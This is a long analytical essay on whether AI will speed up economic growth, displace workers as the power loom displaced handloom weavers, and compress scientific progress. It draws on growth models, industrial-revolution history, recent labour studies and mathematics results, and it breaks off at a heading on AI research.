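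She accepts that they may be right about how fast institutions will change, and that the labour market of 2035 may still be recognisable. She objects mainly to the conclusion they draw, because a technology's gradual spread shows that institutions are slow but reveals little about how different the world will be afterwards. Earlier tools helped people think, whereas AI does some of the thinking, so she doubts that electricity is the right precedent.

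AI has gained users faster than electricity did. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. David found that in 1899, twenty years after Edison's bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric light. But homes needed wires and a power station first, while someone who already owns a phone can try a chatbot in a minute.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to figures like these by citing a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most of them used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Early factories that used an electric motor to turn their old shafts had also adopted electricity, but this changed very little. A better measure for AI would be how many firms have rebuilt their work around it. Software firms are probably furthest along, partly because they had the least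 to rebuild. Whether they can change the whole economy depends on how much other sectors hold them back.

### Weak links

Jones often illustrates this problem with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Perfect parts everywhere else would not have saved it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer to build an economic model in which one bad component ruins a product. Weak links in an economy have a similar but less drastic effect.

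Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks, all of them necessary. How much scarce tasks limit the gains from the others depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. If σ is below 1, output stays finite even when most tasks can be done in unlimited amounts.

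The arithmetic is simplest when σ is one half. Total output Y then depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, like this:

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

The constants a₁, a₂ and so on reflect how important each task is. Each term on the right, divided by the total, is that task's share of the value of output. If AI supplies an infinite amount of task 1, whose share is s, the term a₁/Y₁ falls to zero. Then 1/Y falls to (1 − s) times its old value, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

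The gain from speeding up one task is limited by that task's share of the economy, just as making a stage that takes 2% of a journey's time instantaneous shortens the journey by 2%, however slow that stage was. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For a task with a 30% share, the factor would be 1/0.7, a gain of 43%.

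For other values of σ, the factor is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The gains are very sensitive to it:

| What becomes free and unlimited | Share of output | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A larger group of tasks | 30% | 17% | 43% | 192% |
| All cognitive work (half of labour) | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

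Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 in January 2026 and lowered it to 0.3 in March. Their main evidence is a large literature on how easily firms swap labour for capital, which mostly finds elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates also reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously, but the share of national income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers could easily replace everything else, their share should have grown.

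These calculations can make AI look less important than it would be. A 50% gain over ten years would add about four percentage points a year to growth, enough to triple the current American rate. The calculations also keep the output of every other task fixed. If AI did all office work, many office workers would move to other jobs, such as nursing or construction, and output there would rise too.

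Electricity shows another limit of the method. Devine estimates that driving machinery probably accounted for about a twentieth of production costs. By the same formula, with σ at one half, free and unlimited power would have raised a factory's output by about 5%. Crocker reported gains of 20 or 30% in factories that still had to pay for electricity. The formula misses these gains because it assumes that cheaper power leaves the other tasks unchanged, whereas electricity let managers reorganise all of them. Free software might do the same for offices, hospitals and government departments, though factories took decades to reorganise around electricity.

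### Past automation and future growth

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to ask how much of past growth came from automation. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so switching brings almost no gain at first. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

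They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept improving at the tasks they already did but took over no new ones. At least 87% of the productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping, because the tasks left to people limit overall output.

This result depends heavily on the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. Its estimates put the share at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead over people in American business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation no longer accounts for most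 growth in the model.

In the model's projections, machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. The model is run at two speeds.

If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few forever.

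If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth accelerates. In Jones's May 2026 version of the model, growth reaches 7.3% a year in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. As with the equations in the previous section, the infinite result suggests that the model breaks down before that date.

If people must always do some tasks, the gains from automating the rest can be surprisingly small. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines can never do 5% of tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten class. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, even an unlimited supply of the other 95% would make the economy only about 3.6 times larger. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining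 5%.

### Critics of the weak-link forecasts

Most critics accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) notes that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. In a real economy, inventors would earn the most by improving the tasks that hold everything else back, so research should concentrate on those tasks. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it can't represent AI research that mainly improves AI. And it has no digital workers, which a firm could add much faster than the population grows. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model with them.

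Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the slow pace, forecasting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger thinks the data behind Jones's model, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too early to show the effect of AI that learns many tasks at once. The disagreement is almost entirely about robots. He expects them to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, while the slow version of the model implies the 2040s or later. After that, weak links such as energy would remain, but few would be tasks done by people.

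People will be able to check which side of this disagreement is right. The case for 2030 assumes that recent progress on computer work will extend to manual work, where the evidence is much thinner. Even with good software, someone has to build the robots in large numbers. Self-driving cars are a warning that this could take a long time. In 2005, a self-driving car finished a long desert race organised by the US defence research agency, but more than twenty years later most cars still have human drivers.

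### What the evidence shows so far

AI is improving quickly on tests of real work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as design, animation and architecture. Human graders judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Even at that rate, a client would usually be better off with the human.

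In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried something similar with its own work, grading six recent models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

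Weak links would produce a high average with no complete successes. An otherwise excellent report with one wrong conclusion isn't usable until somebody finds the mistake, and that may take a skilled person most of the time needed to write the report. Weak links could also make progress look slow and then sudden. While one part of a job still needs a person, better AI at the other parts saves some time. Once AI can do that last part too, the firm no longer needs a person for the job. This may partly explain the jump on the Remote Labor Index.

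AI's effect is much less visible in the national figures. Output per hour in American business grew roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2019. The improvement began before AI agents could do long tasks, so AI probably can't explain all of it, and two good years aren't enough to establish a trend. Forecasts for the decade after 2024 were also modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts it at 0.7. The higher figure would be about half the boost from the computer boom.

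The faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4% a year, but the American economy has since grown at about half that rate. To catch up with the simulation by 2030, the growth rate would have to more than triple in about four years. The slower simulation fits the national figures so far, but those figures would look the same if AI agents were about to transform a few industries that are still too small to affect the total.

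## Will workers fare like handloom weavers, or like horses?

AI could ruin the people in one trade long before it changes national statistics. The usual example is Britain's handloom weavers, who made cotton cloth on looms in their own homes. Some machines made them prosperous, and then others made them poor. Some people expect something worse and compare workers to horses, which engines replaced in nearly every job. The weavers' grandchildren found other work, mostly better paid, but no new work replaced the jobs horses lost.

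### The rise and fall of the weavers

Someone has to spin cotton into yarn before anyone can weave it. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and by about 1795 the best mules needed only 300. Yarn became cheap, but people still wove it by hand. Weaving now limited how much cloth could be made, so merchants needed far more weavers and paid them well.

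Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's. Allen also traces how power looms, which ran on steam in factories, took over the work:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | None | None |
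| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | About 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

In the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds around 1820.

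The power loom can't explain all of this. In 1820 it wove only a tenth of the cloth, yet pay had already more than halved. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and by then there were two and a half times as many weavers as in 1792, so part of the fall probably came from too many people doing the same work. Power looms then ended any hope of recovery. If AI makes a skilled job easy for newcomers, pay in that job could likewise fall before AI can do it alone.

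Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped bring the power loom into use. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 passed the shuttle about 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. The power loom could still compete, with the help of a new machine for preparing the yarn, because hand-woven cloth was expensive. Without the boom in weavers' pay, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed looms did not reach until around 1820. In Ulster, where wages were low, people were still weaving linen by hand in the 1840s. Manufacturers there switched to power after famine and emigration had made labour scarce.

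Workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the protests stopped because weaving absorbed the people who lost their work. Weavers had no similar trade to move into. Power looms employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, mostly women and children, whom factory owners could pay less. From 1811 the Luddites, bands of textile workers, broke machines across the Midlands and the north of England, and Parliament responded by making machine-breaking punishable by death. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed up to 18 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ormerod's *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution* describes the textile town of Oldham in the 1820s as close to revolution, with local officials so frightened that they gave in to workers' demands.

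### Did other workers gain?

Many people think the weavers were only the worst case of a wider problem. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker across the British economy rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what a worker's pay could buy, rose 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. Allen named the earlier period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

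Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Owners saved much of these profits and built more mills and machines. By the middle of the century capital had caught up, and wages began to rise with output. AI also needs enormous investment, in chips and data centres, so the worry about a second pause is understandable. In later work, Allen finds that average wages in the United States have been flat since 1973 even though output per worker has grown.

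How long the original pause lasted, and whether there was one, depends on the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found that Allen's method gives 39% growth in output per worker, not 46%, and compared several estimates of wages:

| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Allen gave it | 46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | 39% |
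| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

On Clark's figures there was no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates, and accepts that workers' living standards rose more slowly than output. But he rejects the idea that employers took a growing share of income at workers' expense. Manufactured goods became much cheaper, while the things workers spent most of their money on did not. Workers could therefore receive the same share of income while their living standards rose more slowly than output. Labour's share of national income hardly changed. The share going to profits rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860 because landowners' share fell.

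Population growth also held wages back. Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate in *Considering the Counterfactual* that the English population could grow only 0.4% a year before 1760 without pushing wages down, and 1.5% a year afterwards. They find that without industry, the population boom of the time would have been catastrophic for wages.

ITIF brought this dispute into the argument about AI in December 2025. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* blames the period's poor wages on war debts, bad harvests and slow productivity growth, and accuses critics of technology of using a doubtful story to slow AI down. ITIF is right that the story is doubtful, and the finding it cites about labour's share appears to be Crafts's. But it is wrong to distrust the idea of an "Engels' pause" on the grounds that the term came from Engels, because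 Allen coined it in 2009.

ITIF's argument is also about the average worker, and an average can rise while one trade collapses. Allen estimates that about one British man in ten wove cotton in the early 19th century. Historians disagree about what happened to other workers' wages, but they agree that the weavers' wages fell.

### Why horses lost their jobs

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, after power looms had begun to spread, he changed his mind in print, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work there would be no demand for labour. Demand for labour has disappeared in this way for horses, but never for people.

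For a long time new technology created work for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the comparison, notes that a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. Canals made transport so cheap that people shipped far more, though some observers had expected them to put horses out of work. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade, and between Liverpool and Manchester the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within three years. But railways also needed horse-drawn wagons to carry goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

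Engines were different because, over decades, they came to do everything that horses did. Early tractors could plough but were too big to work between rows of growing crops, and a general-purpose tractor that could do both appeared only in 1924. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about three million by 1960, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The economist Wassily Leontief, who made the comparison famous, predicted that human labour would decline in the same way.

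The history of horses is a warning against the common argument that machines will create enough new work for people because they always have. By 1900, machines had been creating enough new work for horses for centuries, but engines later replaced most working horses.

### When machines cap wages, and when they don't

Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour, and an AI system that does the whole job equally well costs $40 for the same amount of work. The cost then halves every year:

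| Years later | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an hour's work by AI | $40 | $20 | $10 | $5 | $1.25 | $0.04 |

An employer who cares only about the work won't pay a person more than the machine costs, so the bottom row is also the highest wage the accountant can get. It falls below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 in about two and a half years. Ten years before the table starts, at the same rate of decline, the AI would have cost about $41,000 an hour, and its price could have halved ten times without it taking anyone's job. Wages could therefore look safe for a decade and then collapse over the next three years.

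In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson reaches a similar result with a model of the whole economy. In the model, wages rise while computers do only a few jobs, because computers make the remaining human work more valuable. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

The cap applies only if AI can do the whole job. If it does nine-tenths of an accountant's work, one accountant can serve ten times as many clients. If clients want much more accounting at the lower price, accountants could become better paid, like weavers in 1800. If clients want the same amount as before, nine in ten accountants lose their jobs.

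Scarce computing power could also keep wages up. Suppose AI could do an hour of the accountant's work for $1 in chips and electricity, but the same chips could earn $100 doing drug research. No one would rent them out for accounting at less than $100, so the accountant keeps the job at $40. Economists call this comparative advantage. People keep the work where their disadvantage is smallest, even if the machine is better at everything. The protection lasts only while computing power is too scarce to do all the more valuable work. If firms build enough chips to finish the drug research with some to spare, the rental price falls towards $1.

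Comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work, and the essay on horse employment explains why with the example of a farm. In a day, a tractor can plough 5 acres or do 50 ton-miles of hauling (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A horse can plough 1 acre or do 5 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse is relatively better at ploughing. If the farmer has 3 acres to plough, using the horse for one of them frees the tractor to do 10 more ton-miles. The horse's day of work is therefore worth whatever 10 ton-miles of hauling earns. If that is less than the daily cost of keeping a horse, the farmer is better off without it. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that there was always a wage at which all of England's horses could have kept working, but that it didn't cover their feed.

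Tractors even made feed cheaper, with the price of hay halving between 1910 and 1930. That wasn't enough to keep horses in work, probably because stables, vets and the farmer's own time cost as much as ever. AI could make a wider range of goods cheaper than tractors did, so a low wage might buy more than it does today. Housing is a harder case because AI can't make more land where people want to live.

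Customers might also prefer to pay a person for some services. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think this is the strongest reason to expect that work will survive, and give sports, theatre, teaching and therapy as examples. Suppose, in Hanson's model, that labour's share of output falls from 25% to 5% because people are needed only for services that customers want from a person. Wages fall by four-fifths. But the economy now doubles every 27 months, so if labour's share stays at 5%, wages recover in between five and six years and then rise far higher. That share would shrink if customers gradually stopped caring whether their therapist was human.

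The usual answer to Leontief is that people can move to new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, argue that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. That has been true for two centuries, during which each machine could do only what it was designed to do. It would stop being true if AI could learn new tasks as soon as they appeared, so whether workers fare like weavers or like horses seems to depend mainly on whether AI gains that ability.

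### Who decides who gains?

Acemoglu and Johnson think the outcome for workers depends on people's choices as well as on what the machines can do. In their view, workers share in the gains only if the technology creates new tasks for people, instead of just taking over old ones, and workers have enough power to claim a part. Neither condition held in Britain before about 1830. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, the state stopped workers from bargaining together, and factory owners quietly agreed not to hire one another's workers. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created many new kinds of job, unions grew, and more men got the vote.

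The timing fits the claim about new tasks better than the claim about power. Real wages started rising steadily in the second half of the 1830s, when railways were spreading, but most working men couldn't vote until 1867 or later, and unions got full legal recognition only in 1871. Political reform may have mattered more for working conditions than for wages. For example, Knowable Magazine describes how the Factory Act of 1833 limited child labour and sent inspectors to enforce the limits.

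Acemoglu and Johnson want AI developers to build tools that help people do more difficult work, and they warn against tools that replace workers or watch them minute by minute. In the magazine's example of a helpful tool, health workers with no experience of lung ultrasound used AI to record good-quality scans. Developers may not favour such tools, because a firm that can sell a system to replace a $40-an-hour worker has a strong reason to build it.

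If AI can fully replace labour, raising workers' pay stops being a good way to share the gains, because employers can do without them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people, unlike horses, can own the machines and can vote for a share in them. Alaska puts some of its oil revenue into a fund that paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Sharing the gains from AI this way would depend on people still having political influence once the economy no longer needs their work.

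Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI was part of another industrial revolution, with new threats to human dignity, justice and labour. He said he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the condition of workers in the industrial age. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also held that a worker was owed enough to live on and had a right to form associations. That position is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's second condition, though it had a different starting point.

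Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, a wider subject than that of *Rerum Novarum*, the condition of workers. The timing also differs. *Rerum Novarum* came out more than 70 years after Peterloo, by which time British wages had been rising for half a century. Leo XIV is writing while economists still disagree about whether AI has put many people out of work.

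### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence that AI has begun to displace workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used payroll records covering millions of American workers and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, or 16% in an updated version of the paper. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed.

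The comparison controls for anything that affects a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. It is worse at ruling out causes that affect one kind of job. For example, technology firms hired many young programmers during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, around the time ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the pattern remained when they excluded technology firms, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

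Other studies found little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, and the study could rule out effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Americans were moving between occupations not much faster than when the internet arrived.

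These results conflict less than they seem to. A firm that stops hiring beginners doesn't change the pay of the people it already employs, and workers in their early twenties are too few to change the national mix of occupations much. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, fits this reading. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, an estimate that was barely statistically significant.

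If this is the start of something like the weavers' decline, it has begun with jobs rather than pay. Weavers' pay collapsed first, while their numbers held up for more than a decade, because merchants paid by the piece and could cut the rate at any time. Modern employers rarely cut salaries and find it easier not to replace someone who leaves. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the years when AI mostly meant chatbots that helped with parts of a job. Agents that finish a day's programming on their own are much closer to the power loom, and it will take a year or two of payroll records to measure their effect on workers.

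## Could AI fit a century of scientific progress into a decade?

Power looms sped up weaving, but people still had to design the next loom. AI already does part of the research that improves AI. It also helps prove theorems and design drugs, so its largest effects may come through science.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet missiles in Cuba, takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

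If a century of scientific progress happened in a decade, people would have a tenth of the time to respond to it, because they would still sleep, argue and hold elections at the usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, wrote that if the US government had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

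### How the estimate works

The thought experiment describes the danger of such a decade, and a separate estimate is meant to show that one is likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same thinking. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computation AI needs for work of the same quality falls about tenfold a year. Together, these two AI trends multiply the thinking AI can do by about 25 each year.

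As long as AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, growth in AI's research output hardly affects the total. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, the total grows almost as fast as AI's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps within one.

By a rough calculation, fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade would require research effort to nearly double every year, ending about 850 times higher than it is now. This assumes that human effort would otherwise keep growing 4% a year, so the next hundred years would use about 1,260 times as much research as the world now does in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse get a similar answer, at least 600 times, from a model in which each advance makes the next one harder to find and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's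 work.

| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | 1.04-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Effort needed for a century in a decade | About 2-fold | At least 600-fold |
| AI research effort, cautious case | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| AI research effort, fast case | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The cautious case assumes that training runs stop getting bigger once AI matches human researchers, and that other improvements slow down too. The margin is so wide that the exact growth rates don't matter much. Even if researchers duplicated so much work that doubling their number raised their output by only about 40%, effort would have to rise about 25,000-fold by the rough calculation, still far less than 10 million-fold.

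The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments by raising the effort required another tenfold, to about 10,000 times. But if experiments are weak links, no amount of thinking can make up for the shortage. Under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of one half, if thinking makes up 60% of the cost of research in a field, unlimited thinking multiplies the field's output by 1/0.4, or 2.5. For a tenfold gain, thinking would have to make up 90% of the cost.

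MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments. Robots could later run the laboratories. They add that the speed of science is an average over all fields, so enough progress in mathematics and computing could amount to a century's worth overall even if medicine made none. This is correct, but patients waiting for new cancer drugs would not see a century of progress in their treatment.

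Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a bolder forecast for biology, which depends heavily on experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. cpwalker notes in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* that Amodei names the speed of the physical world, scarce data and regulation as the main limits. Amodei thinks these limits rule out an instant transformation, but that very capable AI would gradually find ways around them.

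Blekhman disputes forecasts like this one in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. As an example, Blekhman cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who compared AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to a billion years of doctoral work done in one year. Biology did not advance by that much, because finding a protein's shape is one step among many.

### What the Manhattan Project started with

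The best-known precedent for a burst of progress is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and it tested the first bomb in July 1945.

The project's speed depended on physics that was already understood. Chemists in Berlin had found evidence of fission in December 1938, and physicists explained it within weeks. By early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, had calculated that a bomb might need only a kilogram or so of the rare form of uranium. That figure was too low, but the project's leaders knew from the start that a bomb was probably possible and roughly how it would work.

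The Manhattan Project also depended on money and factories. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people. More than 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Ten times as many physicists at Los Alamos would not have produced the uranium any sooner. Nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work best, so the army paid for several at once.

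Even at Los Alamos, progress sometimes had to wait for materials. In 1944 the first reactor-made plutonium turned out to be unsuitable for the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece into another, and the laboratory had to reorganise around a much harder design. Physicists had suspected the problem but couldn't measure it until a reactor had made samples.

The Manhattan Project is therefore a good precedent for using AI to reach a known goal by a known route, such as designing an antibody that sticks to a particular molecule. It is a much weaker guide to diseases whose causes nobody understands. Finding those causes is more like discovering fission, which surprised the chemists who did it. The project also took its scientists from other work, so physics as a whole did not speed up. AI would have an advantage over 1942 because it would add researchers without taking any from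 other work.

### More papers, but more progress?

Since the Second World War, governments have added many more researchers without a matching rise in discoveries. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse include falling research productivity in their model, so it doesn't refute the estimate by itself.

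Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *Could AI slow science?* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). They doubt that a shortage of research effort is holding science back. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed on the measures they review. For example, scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

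Their best illustration is from geology, where many scientists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth before they understood that continents move. More papers on cooling would not have led to the right theory. They also reject the idea that the easy discoveries are gone, arguing that better tools keep opening new fields.

Their evidence has weaknesses, some of which they admit. One of their measures of breakthroughs relies on citations, and by that measure AlphaFold isn't a breakthrough. Progress could also have stayed constant despite far more researchers because problems were getting harder, and in that case a huge supply of AI researchers would help a lot.

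Data on scientists who use AI fit the worry about papers fairly well. Research described in Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* found that these scientists publish about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics in science shrinks by nearly 5%. AI may not explain all of the threefold difference, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's messages.

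Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the testing of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders. The longer backlogs mean that much of the time saved at the desk hasn't yet turned into results. They don't mean that science has slowed, since a scientist with more ideas to choose from can test the best ones.

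### What happened in mathematics

The estimate should work best in mathematics, because the field needs almost no experiments and computers can check many proofs. In August 2026, METR found that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated, but the evidence was weak. Mathematicians posted twice as many papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, in July as in January. Yet AI had helped solve only three problems that year from five well-known lists of open problems.

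On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, which contain at least 372 full or partial proofs of open problems by the count in Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026). Computers had checked about 300 of them, and each took about three hours of computing. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others quickly confirmed the computer-checked proof and cut it to 76,000 lines.

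*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the blogger djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is over sixty times the earlier average rate, while fitting a century of progress into a decade requires only a tenfold speedup. In August, Schneier on Security had argued that AI's results were either counterexamples or known techniques applied to new problems. By djbinder's count, counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI does not depend especially on them.

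A list of old problems can't measure everything mathematicians do, and at this rate it will soon run out. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, worries that good open problems are becoming scarce. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to keep promising ideas secret. They have usually found new questions while struggling with old ones, and it's unclear whether solving a problem with AI in three hours produces equally good questions.

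### AI that does AI research

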